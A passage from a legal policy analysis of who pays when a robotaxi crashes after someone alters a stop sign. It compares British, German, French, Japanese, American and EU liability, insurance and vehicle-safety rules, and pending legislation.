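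The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) lists concerns from insurers, lawyers, industry and consumer groups among the reasons for reviewing the regime. The Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026, which runs until 14 January 2027. Its provisional proposals, set out in *Product liability*, would extend the Act to software and AI systems, give courts a clearer structure for deciding what counts as a defect, and create a presumption of defect where evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain. The Commission proposes to keep the existing defences but update them for digital products, which might address knowledge that emerges after sale.

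The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. Britain's first robotaxi services will therefore probably start under the 1987 Act.

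## The view that the operator or its insurer should pay first

To win a claim against the manufacturer in Europe or America, the cyclist usually has to show that something was wrong with the vehicle. That can mean hiring experts, obtaining the company's data and waiting years for a decision, while the medical bills arrive immediately. Supporters of this view want the operator or its insurer to pay first, so that the cyclist would only have to show that the robotaxi caused the injury. Whoever paid could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, the road authority and the teenager.

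Insurers are better placed than victims to argue over who is ultimately liable. They handle many similar claims, employ specialists and can afford to wait. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission thought individuals were unlikely to bring product liability claims over automated vehicles because these are difficult, expensive and often fail. They expected most litigation to be between insurers and manufacturers, who would often settle out of court.

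There is also a moral argument that the operator should pay first, because it chose to run the vehicle and profits from it, while the cyclist gets nothing from the service and has no say in how it works. A critic can answer that this makes an operator who did nothing wrong pay for somebody else's crime, the objection that persuaded the court in the Tylenol case. But if the operator does not pay and the teenager cannot, the cyclist, who also did nothing wrong, bears the loss.

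### Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018

Motor insurance in Britain normally pays because a driver is liable, usually for negligence. This does not work for a robotaxi with no driver. In 2016 the British government proposed extending compulsory motor insurance to cover product liability, but many lawyers and insurers objected. The Department for Transport's *Pathway to driverless cars* (2017) explains their objections that product claims expire ten years into a product's life and that the law does not control the terms of product liability policies as it does for motor policies. The government decided instead that one insurer should cover both the human driver and the automated system, and should pay the victim directly.

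Section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable when "an accident is caused by an automated vehicle when driving itself" and somebody suffers damage as a result. Damage includes death, injury and most harm to property, but not harm to the vehicle. People inside or outside the vehicle can claim. The law allows some public bodies to run vehicles without insurance, in which case the body pays as owner.

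The exceptions are narrow. The insurer does not have to pay the person in charge if their negligence in letting the vehicle drive itself at the wrong time was the sole cause of the accident. A policy can also exclude injuries to an insured person that result directly from prohibited software changes made by that person or with their knowledge, or from their failure to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay a cyclist hurt in such a crash, but can then reclaim the money from the insured person as far as the policy allows.

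No exception covers tampering by an outsider, and the Act prohibits insurers from adding one. The Department for Transport said in 2017 that an insurer could not refuse to pay a victim on the grounds that somebody had hacked the vehicle. An insurer would have even less reason to refuse if somebody had altered a sign instead.

The cyclist's own carelessness can reduce the payment, but the rule is awkwardly drafted. The court has to imagine that the claim is against someone other than the insurer, and then treat the vehicle's behaviour as the insurer's fault. In their first consultation paper, in 2018, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission worried that this might lead courts to compare the vehicle with a human driver. In their example, a person would struggle to see a cyclist riding at night without lights, but a vehicle with lidar might have no difficulty, so it could be unfair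 to reduce the cyclist's compensation as much as in a crash with an ordinary car.

Under section 5, anyone else who was liable to the cyclist becomes liable to the insurer to the same extent once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed the amount due to the cyclist. The insurer has two years to bring a claim. If it recovers more than it paid, it must give the difference to the cyclist.

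In the hypothetical crash, the insurer would pay the cyclist $1,000,000 and could recover at most $20,000 from the teenager. It could recover the other $980,000 only if the manufacturer or the road authority was also liable. The government accepted in 2017 that insurers would bear any losses they could not recover, for instance when a manufacturer successfully argued that nobody could have discovered the defect.

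### Whether the vehicle causes a crash that began with an altered sign

An insurer that wanted to avoid paying would argue that the teenager, not the robotaxi, caused the crash. The Act does not define causation. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart explained in 2018 that courts start by asking whether the accident would have happened without the vehicle, but also consider fairness and the purpose of the law. The Commissions did not think the Act would apply if a cyclist was so surprised to see an automated vehicle that he lost control and hit a pedestrian. It might well apply if the vehicle had frightened the cyclist by changing lanes erratically, even without touching him.

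The invented crash is easier than either example, because the robotaxi drove through the junction and hit the cyclist itself. Section 8 of the Act also covers an accident that an automated vehicle "partly" caused, so the insurer gains little by showing that the teenager was a cause too. The third consultation paper from the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, published in 2020, provides some further support. When the Commissions proposed the aggravated offence that became section 22B, they gave the example of a person who removes a traffic sign, which leads an automated vehicle to hit and kill a pedestrian. They readily treated the vehicle as a cause of that death.

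The insurer might also argue that deliberate sabotage is not an "accident", but that argument is likely to fail. In *Chief Constable of West Midlands Police v Billingham* (1979), a man had deliberately set a police car rolling downhill, and the court held that an ordinary person would still call the result an accident. The case concerned a different road traffic statute, but reading the word more narrowly in the 2018 Act would defeat that Act's purpose.

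The insurer has a better argument in a case like the hacked traffic lights, if another car hits a robotaxi that correctly entered the junction on green. A court might decide that the robotaxi was merely present rather than a cause of the crash. The Commissions were similarly unsure about a human driver who runs into the back of an automated vehicle and pushes it into the car in front. A fake pedestrian that makes a robotaxi brake suddenly is closer to their example of an automated vehicle that swerves to avoid an erratic cyclist and hits a parked car. They thought a court might find that the vehicle caused that damage even though the cyclist was at fault.

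Most insurers wanted guidance on causation so that they could price the risk, while many lawyers preferred to leave it to the courts. In their final report, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission concluded that the Act was "good enough for now" and that the government should review it after some experience with real crashes. Of the 58 respondents who answered the question, 38 agreed. The claimants' law firm Stewarts was among those asking for clearer legislation, because it feared victims would face long and expensive legal battles.

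Waiting is reasonable for unusual collisions, since nobody can list them all in advance, but less so for tampering, which the Commissions foresaw clearly enough to recommend a new crime. Parliament could settle the main question with one sentence stating that a third party's act does not prevent the vehicle from being a cause.

### Vehicles outside the British scheme

Section 2 makes the insurer liable only if the vehicle is insured. When an uninsured driver of an ordinary car injures somebody, the victim can turn to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which is funded by insurers. But the Bureau pays claims that the victim has against a driver, and under the 2018 Act no claim arises if an automated vehicle is uninsured. A cyclist hit by such a vehicle could therefore be worse off than one hit by an uninsured human driver.

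Everyone who responded to the Commissions on this point agreed that the government should close the gap, and the Commissions wanted it closed before any vehicle was authorised. In December 2025, the government said in a Department for Transport call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, that it was still working on the problem with the Bureau. The gap matters more for private owners, who might let a policy lapse or buy one that covers only human driving, than for large robotaxi companies, which are unlikely to forget their insurance.

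The scheme also excludes vehicles that the government has not recognised as self-driving, which at present means any vehicle not on a list kept by the Secretary of State. HCR Law's *Introduction of driverless vehicles* (2026) explains that authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will replace the list, while the insurer's direct liability will remain. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. If a robotaxi in an earlier pilot scheme is not on the list, a person it injures cannot use section 2 and may have to prove negligence or a defect.

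### German keeper liability

Germany's road traffic statute dates from 1909 (Magnus 2020) and applies the same basic rule to automated vehicles as to ordinary ones. Under section 7, the vehicle's "holder", or keeper, must compensate anyone injured or whose property is damaged during its operation (juris, *Road Traffic Act*, English translation). The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle on its own account, so for a robotaxi it would normally be the operator. The victim does not have to prove fault, and ACE (2023), a German motoring club, says autonomous driving functions do not change this. The victim can also claim directly from the keeper's insurer. For automated driving, the statute caps the keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries at €10 million per accident, twice the usual amount.

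The keeper escapes liability if force majeure caused the accident. German courts apply this exception only to an event that comes from outside the vehicle's operation, is too extraordinary to foresee, and is impossible to prevent even with the utmost care. Sabotage clearly comes from outside. In a presentation on cyberattacks, Schwartz (2021) agreed but doubted that a deliberate attack would be extraordinary enough, because the number of attacks is likely to rise.

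The same reasoning applies more strongly to altered signs, which were common long before robotaxis. A keeper would also struggle to claim that tricks aimed only at machines were unforeseeable. An expert warned the Bundestag in a written statement that machine perception can be attacked in ways that would be inconceivable against human perception. The keeper's strongest case would be a new kind of laser attack that no researcher had described and no reasonable precaution could have stopped. Even then, a court might decide that sensor deception is a risk of operating a vehicle that depends on sensors.

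Until 2002, a German keeper could avoid liability by proving that the accident was unavoidable, which was much easier than proving force majeure. Under that rule, an operator could have argued that its robotaxi reacted to the altered sign as well as any vehicle could. That argument still matters when two vehicles collide and their keepers divide the loss, but it no longer defeats a cyclist's claim.

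Section 7 also makes anyone who uses a vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent liable in place of the keeper, unless the keeper's carelessness made that use possible. A hacker who took over the steering might count as such a user, but the teenager would not, because altering a sign is not using the robotaxi.

### France's 1985 law

Article 2 of France's traffic accident law of 5 July 1985, often called the Badinter law, expressly bars a vehicle's driver or keeper from relying on force majeure or the act of a third party to defeat a victim's claim. The law applies whenever a motor vehicle is "involved" in a traffic accident, which is a looser requirement than causing it. A French court would therefore not need to decide whether the teenager or the robotaxi was the real cause.

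The cyclist's own carelessness would not reduce their compensation for personal injury either. An adult cyclist loses the claim only for an inexcusable fault that was the sole cause of the accident, and children under 16 and people over 70 have even stronger protection. The insurer generally must make an offer within eight months.

The weak point is that the 1985 law covers only "accidents". French courts have refused to apply it when somebody deliberately inflicted the harm, for example by driving at the victim. A collision caused by a teenager's prank with a stop sign probably still counts as an accident, because the teenager did not mean to hurt anyone. If a saboteur altered the sign to cause a collision, an insurer could argue that the law did not apply, even though the operator intended no harm. The cyclist might then have to claim from France's compensation fund for victims of crime.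 It would be strange for the cyclist to lose the simpler claim because the tamperer was more malicious. The *Billingham* decision makes that result less likely in Britain.

### Japan's approach to hacked vehicles

In Japan, the Automobile Liability Security Act of 1955 makes the person who puts a vehicle into service for their own benefit liable for deaths and injuries. To avoid liability, that person must prove that they and the driver took proper care, that the victim or some other third party was at fault, and that the vehicle had no defect. The teenager's act would help a robotaxi company prove only that a third party was at fault. The company would still have to prove that its driving system had no defects, an issue the cyclist would otherwise have to dispute with the manufacturer.

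In 2018, a study group at Japan's transport ministry recommended keeping the 1955 rules for automated vehicles for the time being, but treating a hacked vehicle much like a stolen one. When a thief causes a crash, an owner who looked after the vehicle properly may not be liable, because the owner has lost control of it, and a government scheme then compensates the victim. The group thought the same scheme should pay when a hacker takes over a vehicle, unless the owner had neglected its security, for instance by not installing updates.

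This solution fits hacking better than tampering. A robotaxi that misreads a stop sign is still running its operator's software and doing its operator's business, so the comparison with theft fails and the operator should remain liable. The government scheme would also pay far less than the cyclist's loss, because it is capped at the compulsory insurance limits of ¥30 million for a death and ¥40 million for the most severe disabilities.

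### Operators' negligence in the United States

American law generally has no equivalent of section 2. The cyclist must establish that the operator is liable before the operator's insurer has to pay. Some states have no-fault insurance, which pays without proof of liability but covers much less. New York's basic cover, for example, pays a cyclist hit by a car up to $50,000 for medical costs, lost earnings and similar expenses, but nothing for pain. That limit is 5% of the cyclist's loss in the invented crash.

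For the rest, the cyclist could claim that the operator ran the service carelessly. Suppose the robotaxi had stopped because its map didn't match its camera images, and a remote assistant told it to continue without checking for cross traffic. The company would normally be liable for its employee's mistake, just as a delivery firm is liable for its drivers, and the cyclist would not have to prove a defect in the software. A company that hired a contractor for remote assistance might dispute its liability. In Britain, the Department for Transport expects licensed operators to keep ultimate legal and regulatory responsibility for overseeing journeys even if they contract out remote operations.

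The operator might also have failed to act on a warning. In the invented crash, somebody reported the altered sign to the road authority, but there is no evidence that the operator knew. The claim against the operator would be much stronger if the authority had passed on the report, or if several of the operator's vehicles had recorded a missing stop sign at that junction over the previous two days. An operator with a fleet can notice such a pattern when a single driver could not. It could then have corrected its map, slowed its vehicles or avoided the junction until someone repaired the sign.

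Passengers often have a stronger claim than people outside the vehicle. Many states require businesses that carry the public to take more than ordinary care, and California's Civil Code requires "the utmost care and diligence". If a robotaxi with a passenger ran the altered stop sign, the passenger might win a claim that the cyclist lost on the same facts. The duty also matters when somebody traps a robotaxi with cones. Even if the company could not have prevented the trap, it can be negligent if it ignores a frightened passenger's calls or fails to contact the police.

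An October 2023 crash in San Francisco shows how an operator may end up paying for an accident that someone else set off. A human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, and fled. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later settled with her for a reported $8 million to $12 million. Although the case did not involve tampering, and the dragging was a separate failure by the vehicle, the original wrongdoer had disappeared, as many tamperers will, and the operator had the money to pay.

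A private owner who rejected an important update could also be liable, but is a less promising defendant. The cyclist would have to prove that the update would have helped the vehicle recognise this altered sign, and the owner may have few assets beyond an insurance policy.

### American insurance requirements

The amount of insurance that American states require varies widely. California requires companies that test or deploy driverless vehicles to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. Florida requires $1 million of cover for vehicles in a robotaxi network. Texas applies its ordinary minimum, which is $30,000 for each injured person. California's amount is five times the cyclist's loss, while Florida's would just cover it and Texas's would cover only 3% of it. The difference matters less when the operator is a large company that can pay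 a judgment itself.

Exclusions may also cause disputes. The common exclusion for intentional harm should not apply, because it concerns harm that the insured intended, and the tamperer is not insured under the policy. A cyber exclusion is a greater threat to coverage. An insurer could argue that a fake satellite signal is a cyberattack, but it would have trouble arguing the same about paint on a stop sign. In Britain, DWF's *Clearing the road ahead* expects operators to buy separate cyber insurance for attacks on, or interference with, their systems. The two insurers might then dispute which of them should bear the loss, but under the 2018 Act the motor insurer would still have to pay the cyclist.

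American insurers have been concerned about malicious interference for years. *Rethinking Insurance and Liability in the Transformative Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Anderson, Kalra and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 workshop where participants identified hacking as a very important issue for the industry. They also thought California's Proposition 103 might make automated vehicles difficult to insure. That law, which voters passed in 1988, bases car insurance prices mainly on the driver's safety record, mileage and years of experience, and a robotaxi has no driver to assess.

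### When the operator also makes the vehicle

The cyclist's position is simpler when one company designs the driving system and runs the service, as Waymo does. The company cannot blame a separate manufacturer for the software or a separate operator for sending the vehicle out. The cyclist can argue both negligence and defective design against the same defendant, and does not have to know which department made the mistake.

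Recourse becomes more complicated when the policyholder is also the manufacturer. American insurers generally cannot recover from their own policyholder for the risk they agreed to cover, so a motor insurer that paid the cyclist might be unable to sue the company as manufacturer. In Britain, section 5 gives the insurer a claim against "any other person" liable to the cyclist. Read literally, this includes a policyholder that is liable as manufacturer, but the policy may prevent such a claim. The company might also raise the defence that it never supplied the vehicle to anyone else, and the insurer would then have to prove negligence. These problems do not affect the cyclist, and the insurer can allow for them when it sets the premium. A company that insures itself does not need recourse, because it pays for the crash and can also change the software.

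### Whether the payer can improve the vehicle

The main objection to this view is that the payer may be unable to prevent the next crash. A taxi firm that buys its robotaxis from a manufacturer cannot rewrite the software that misreads signs, and neither can its insurer. If they pay for every crash caused by tampering, the manufacturer may have little reason to fix the software.

Supporters reply that the cost will reach the manufacturer anyway. The insurer can sue the manufacturer, or charge more to cover its vehicles, which makes them harder to sell. The Department for Transport suggested in 2017 that insurers might stop covering a manufacturer's vehicles if the manufacturer consistently blocked their claims. Insurers already expect to assess the technology more than the person. A director of motor underwriting told Insurance Times that the industry was moving towards "insuring the behaviours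 of an algorithm". An operator that is separate from the manufacturer can also demand, before buying the vehicles, that the manufacturer promise to cover such losses.

The reply is only partly convincing. The insurer can recover its payment from the manufacturer only if the manufacturer is legally liable, so the insurer has to win the dispute over defects, which the cyclist avoided. Pütz, Murphy and colleagues, in *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles*, found that several barriers in the German system make it hard to shift costs away from the vehicle's owner. If the manufacturer has a good defence, the insurer can be left with the whole loss.

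Insurers can set premiums without proof of a defect, but they need to know which vehicles are easier to mislead. Crashes caused by tampering may be too rare for claims records to show this. If 5,000 robotaxis have one such crash every two years, an insurer covering 500 of them can expect one every 20 years. By then the software will have changed many times. Insurers would need test results to set premiums that reflect the risk, and manufacturers may not want to share them.

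Operators can still reduce the risk without changing the software. They can choose more robust vehicles, check junctions where signs are often damaged, train remote staff, and stop a service when someone reports an attack. Making operators pay encourages these precautions, but it does not ensure that anyone repairs the stop sign, since neither the operator nor its insurer has authority over the road.

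## The view that public authorities should set the standard and keep the signs

The road authority is the only party in the hypothetical crash that can lawfully repair the stop sign. Its crews already repair damaged signs, and one repair protects every vehicle that passes, whoever built it. Similarly, a regulator can require vehicles to be robust to tampering before a manufacturer puts any of them on the road. Courts get involved only after an injury. They decide one case at a time on the evidence the two sides present, and they can reach different conclusions, as they did over poisoned Tylenol and stolen Kias.

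The Kia thefts show the value of setting rules in advance. Canada has required engine immobilisers in most new cars since 2007, so Kia and Hyundai fitted them there. The United States had no such requirement, and its courts had to deal with the thefts afterwards.

A regulator can also act quickly once vehicles are in service. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the company's October 2023 crash in San Francisco. A claim for damages would have taken much longer and would not have removed the other vehicles from the road.

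These advantages help the cyclist only if the rules cover what the teenager did. Officials wrote most vehicle security rules to address hacking, which does not include altering a sign.

### UN and European rules

UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, requires manufacturers to identify and manage cybersecurity risks and to keep monitoring for attacks after sale. It defines cybersecurity as the protection of "electrical or electronic components" from cyber threats. Manufacturers must consider threats such as fake satellite messages and, in one example, the use of a magnet to falsify a gearbox sensor's readings. The regulation therefore covers some tampering as well as hacking, and aiming a laser at a lidar is similar to using the magnet. But a stop sign is not a component of the vehicle, so a manufacturer could argue that it can comply without testing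 altered signs.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, from August 2022, sets conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, at first only in small series of up to 1,500 cars of each type a year. The driving system must obey traffic rules and cope with reasonably foreseeable critical situations in the conditions it was designed for. Vandalised signs are common enough to count as foreseeable, so the cyclist could argue that a robotaxi that cannot handle one breaches the regulation. If a court agreed, the breach would create a presumption of defect under the new product liability directive. The manufacturer would reply that deliberate manipulation is a cybersecurity matter for Regulation 155, though that regulation does not clearly cover signs.

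The clearest European wording is in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes protection against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", a description that fits a sticker on a stop sign well. But Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. The AI Act leaves them to existing EU vehicle law and only obliges the European Commission to take requirements like those in Article 15 into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Until it does, a manufacturer cannot breach Article 15 by selling a robotaxi that a sticker can mislead.

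On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One text is for countries whose officials approve vehicle types before sale. The other is a global technical regulation that countries such as the United States can write into their own law. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the approach rests on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the technical regulation requires manufacturers to validate their systems in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and to monitor them after deployment.

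A safety case can address tampering even if the rules never mention it. A case that assumes every sign will be unaltered is not convincing for city driving, and an approval authority can reject it. But the manufacturer writes the argument and selects most of the evidence, so officials who do not ask about stickers may never learn how the vehicle reacts to them.

The regulation for approving vehicle types is not yet binding. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. If adopted, it would take effect immediately, around the end of January 2027.

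### Britain's safety test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government must also publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It has consulted on draft principles, but the power to authorise vehicles was still not in force in June 2026.

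The comparison with a careful driver covers tampering indirectly. Such a driver would stop at a stop sign with a small sticker on it, so a vehicle that did not would be performing worse. But the test seems to concern the vehicle's overall safety, so a robotaxi that avoids many ordinary crashes could pass even if it misreads signs with one kind of sticker. The regulator could close that gap by asking specifically about manipulated signs and sensors, and nothing in the Act prevents this.

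### American federal and state rules

American federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but none requires an automated driving system to recognise a stop sign. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, can seek a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. NHTSA could seek a recall over altered signs without first writing a standard, but it would need evidence that vehicles were misreading them.

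NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance, updated in 2022, deals with tampering more directly than any binding federal rule. It advises manufacturers to consider modified road signs, fake GPS signals, blinded cameras, and jamming or spoofing of lidar and radar. A manufacturer can ignore this advice without breaking the law, but the cyclist could use it in a negligence case to show that the danger was foreseeable.

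NHTSA now plans binding rules on how automated vehicles behave, according to an interview with its head, Jonathan Morrison, reported in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency will first seek comments on which "behavioral competencies" vehicles should have and how to test them, and it aims to finish before the end of President Trump's term. The article links the plan to recent failures such as Waymo vehicles driving through construction zones at speed. Meanwhile, the agency has mostly been removing requirements. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's review, describes a January request for comments on "vestigial" standards that may no longer serve much safety purpose.

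States fill some of the gap through licensing. California requires permits for driverless vehicles, and its deployment rules have long required companies to certify that their vehicles can detect and respond to cyberattacks, unauthorised intrusions and false control commands. These terms do not ordinarily cover a sign altered with paint. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law. Several notices from the same junction might alert the regulator to an altered sign, but only after the vehicles had driven past it.

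Texas has required state authorisation for commercial driverless services since 28 May 2026. A company has to certify, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic laws and come to a safe stop if the driving system fails. The safe-stop requirement would do little for the cyclist in the invented crash. The robotaxi is working as built, and a system that misreads a sign usually does not detect a failure that would make it stop.

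### Compliance as evidence or as a defence

In most American states, a manufacturer's compliance with every rule is evidence in its favor but does not by itself defeat the cyclist's claim, though the manufacturer will argue that it should. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a court should consider compliance with a safety regulation when deciding whether a product was defective, but can still find a defect.

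Texas gives manufacturers more protection. If a product met a mandatory federal safety standard that governed the risk in question, Texas courts presume that the manufacturer is not liable for the design. The injured person can defeat the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the regulator. No federal standard currently governs the risk of misreading signs, so the presumption should not apply to the hypothetical crash unless NHTSA adopts one.

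Federal law can also displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. Where a federal safety standard covers an aspect of performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical. For lawsuits, though, the same statute provides that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law".

The Supreme Court has nevertheless blocked some lawsuits that would interfere with a federal policy. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), an injured driver claimed that her 1987 Accord should have had an airbag. The Court rejected the claim by five votes to four because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among airbags and other restraints, so that the industry would introduce airbags gradually. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a lawsuit over a lap-only seat belt. The federal standard let manufacturers install lap-only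 belts in certain seats, but giving them that choice was not an important goal of the regulation.

If NHTSA let manufacturers choose between checking signs against a map and checking their shape, the cyclist's claim might depend on the agency's reasons. Federal law would be more likely to block the claim if the agency wanted to encourage different designs while the technology developed, as in *Geier*, than if it only wanted to reduce costs, as in *Williamson*. The lack of a federal rule is unlikely to block a claim. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court let a family sue over a boat without a propeller guard even though the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided not to.

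In Europe, complying with legal requirements is a defence only if the compliance itself caused the defect. The new product liability directive includes this defence, and Britain's Consumer Protection Act has a similar one. It would apply if, say, a regulation forced vehicles to follow their cameras even when the map recorded a stop sign. It would not protect a manufacturer that met the minimum requirements but could lawfully have done more.

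### Liability clauses in the federal bills

Some members of Congress want compliance with a standard to give more protection from common-law liability. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026) would change "does not exempt" to "exempts" in the rule on common-law liability and add the words "for failure to exceed such standard". In August 2026, senators introduced a separate bill with the same aim, the U.S. Congress' *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026), and House members introduced a matching one.

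American Trucking Associations' *ATA Backs Bill to Preserve Universal Vehicle Safety Regs* (2026) argues for the change on the grounds that federal regulators consider engineering data, costs and public comments before they set a standard, whereas a jury sees one injured person and judges in hindsight. A company that meets every standard when it builds a vehicle may find years later that a jury expected more. The complaint about unpredictability is fair, but federal law defines a motor vehicle safety standard as a minimum, and regulators who set a minimum have not necessarily decided that nobody should do better.

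The effect on a tampering case would depend on how courts read the change. The cyclist could argue that nobody can "exceed" a standard that does not exist, so a claim about sign recognition would go ahead. The manufacturer would reply that federal law requires nothing more of a vehicle that meets every applicable standard. The cyclist's reading fits the words better, but Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating whether the exemption covers only risks that a standard addresses.

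A broader bill, U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would require a safety case for every automated driving system. The manufacturer would have to support its conclusion that the system presents no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury, and explain how the vehicle obeys traffic laws and responds to objects and events it is likely to meet. Altered signs could come under those general requirements, but they do not fit the bill's cybersecurity plan, which covers cyberattacks, intrusions and false control commands, much the same threats as California's rules cover.

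Manufacturers would have to give the government the safety case only if it asked. In testimony on an earlier draft, Brooks (2026) objected that companies could put vehicles into service without even a minimal federal safety evaluation. The bill would prevent states from banning the sale of vehicles whose manufacturers had prepared a safety case, although states would keep control over traffic laws and insurance. The bill would preserve common-law liability, so the cyclist could still sue.

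If Congress passed this bill together with the proposed exemption, a manufacturer might argue that its safety case met the federal standard and that the cyclist was demanding more. The cyclist would have a good answer, because a standard that requires the absence of unreasonable risk leaves little more to demand. A jury that found the risk unreasonable would be finding that the manufacturer had failed to meet the standard.

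The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transportation bill, contains a different liability clause. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that the manufacturer of a driverless commercial vehicle would normally take on a human driver's duties. Strict liability and existing common-law defences would remain. A set of answers to US senators published on Newly Possible goes further and treats the companies that develop and deploy automated vehicles as the drivers of all such vehicles.

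Under this approach, if a driverless truck ran a stop sign with a small sticker on it, the manufacturer would struggle to deny negligence, because a careful driver would have stopped. The manufacturer could still argue that the tamperer's crime was a superseding cause. But the clause would not apply to the hypothetical crash, because the bill mainly covers vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds and excludes most robotaxis.

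None of these bills looked close to becoming law in early December 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the SELF DRIVE Act advanced by only 12 votes to 11 in February. The BUILD Act passed in committee by 62 votes to 2, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. But Davis (2026) noted after the November elections, in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, that the full House had never voted on it and probably would not before the new Congress began in January. Bills not passed by then lapse. Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the House transportation committee, has said he will not start from scratch. Some of the BUILD Act's provisions could therefore return in 2027.

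### Whether standards age too quickly

Critics of regulation object that attackers move faster than officials. Even after the forum approves a UN rule, there is a six-month wait for objections, while somebody can post a new sticker design online in an afternoon. A fixed test can also mislead buyers and courts. If the regulator publishes 20 altered signs that a vehicle must recognise, manufacturers will train their systems on those 20, and a vehicle that passes may still misread other altered signs.

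Safety cases and monitoring after sale are meant to solve this, because the manufacturer has to revise its argument when new attacks appear. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the UN rules as the start of a framework that will need continued refinement. The drawback of safety cases is that officials have to judge an argument instead of reading a test result. Sidley expects questions about how American regulators will decide whether a safety case is good enough.

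American law makes the choice harder, because federal vehicle standards must be objective. According to Morrison, a manufacturer should "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. A published list of altered signs would give that certainty but soon be out of date. An obligation to resist reasonably foreseeable manipulation would last longer, but manufacturers would be unsure what it required. A possible compromise is to publish the test procedure but keep the sign designs secret and change them every year, as examiners do with exam questions. Manufacturers would know what kind of test to expect but could not be sure of passing.

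Old standards have some value because old tricks still work on unprotected vehicles. The trick in the invented crash is years old, so even a slow regulator could have required protection against it by now. The objection is much stronger against making compliance a complete defence. If standards fall behind, lawsuits are the main pressure on manufacturers to keep up with newer attacks, and the proposed exemption could remove that pressure where a standard exists.

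If the standard is weak, the cyclist also has nobody to sue for setting it too low. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that victims of aircraft fires could not sue the federal government over how its officials had certified the planes, because the government is immune from suits over its discretionary choices. A claim that NHTSA should have required better sign recognition would probably fail for the same reason.

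### Road authorities' immunities and duties

American states and their agencies also have immunity, so people can sue a road authority only to the extent that state law allows. States usually keep immunity for policy choices, such as whether a junction needs a stop sign or how much to spend on inspections. Judges are reluctant to revise a public budget in a lawsuit about one crash. States are more willing to allow claims over routine maintenance, especially when the authority knew about a problem and did not fix it.

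Texas has unusually specific rules on damaged signs. Under *Tex. Civ. Practice & Remedies Code Section 101.060*, part of the Texas Tort Claims Act, an authority remains immune when a third person removes or destroys a sign, unless the authority fails to correct the problem "within a reasonable time after actual notice". A neighbouring provision on the "absence, condition, or malfunction" of a sign also gives the authority a reasonable time to act, but requires only "notice", which might cover problems the authority should have discovered.

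The difference matters when a place attracts repeated vandalism. In *State of Texas v. Gonzalez* (2002), the Supreme Court of Texas considered an intersection where vandals had repeatedly removed the stop signs. Unknown people apparently removed them again, and a fatal collision followed. A jury found that the Texas Department of Transportation's negligence had caused the collision. The court of appeals upheld the verdict on the theory that extraordinarily frequent vandalism could be a "condition" of the sign. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a sign's tendency to attract vandals was not a condition, and because the state also did not know before the crash that the signs were down, it kept its immunity.

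*Gonzalez* gives authorities little reason to prevent vandalism. A stronger post or a weekly inspection might have saved lives at that intersection, but the state faced no liability for providing neither. A defender of the rule would say that Texas has many signs and that legislators, not juries, should decide how often to inspect them. That argument is reasonable for an ordinary sign but less convincing for one that vandals have already removed several times.

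Proving actual notice can be difficult. In a case before the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2006), people suing Montgomery County argued that it had either removed a stop sign or should have discovered that the sign was missing. One of them testified that he had seen county trucks parked perhaps 50 yards from the intersection on the day of the accident. Such testimony might show what a careful crew would have noticed, but it does not prove that anyone working for the county knew the sign was missing.

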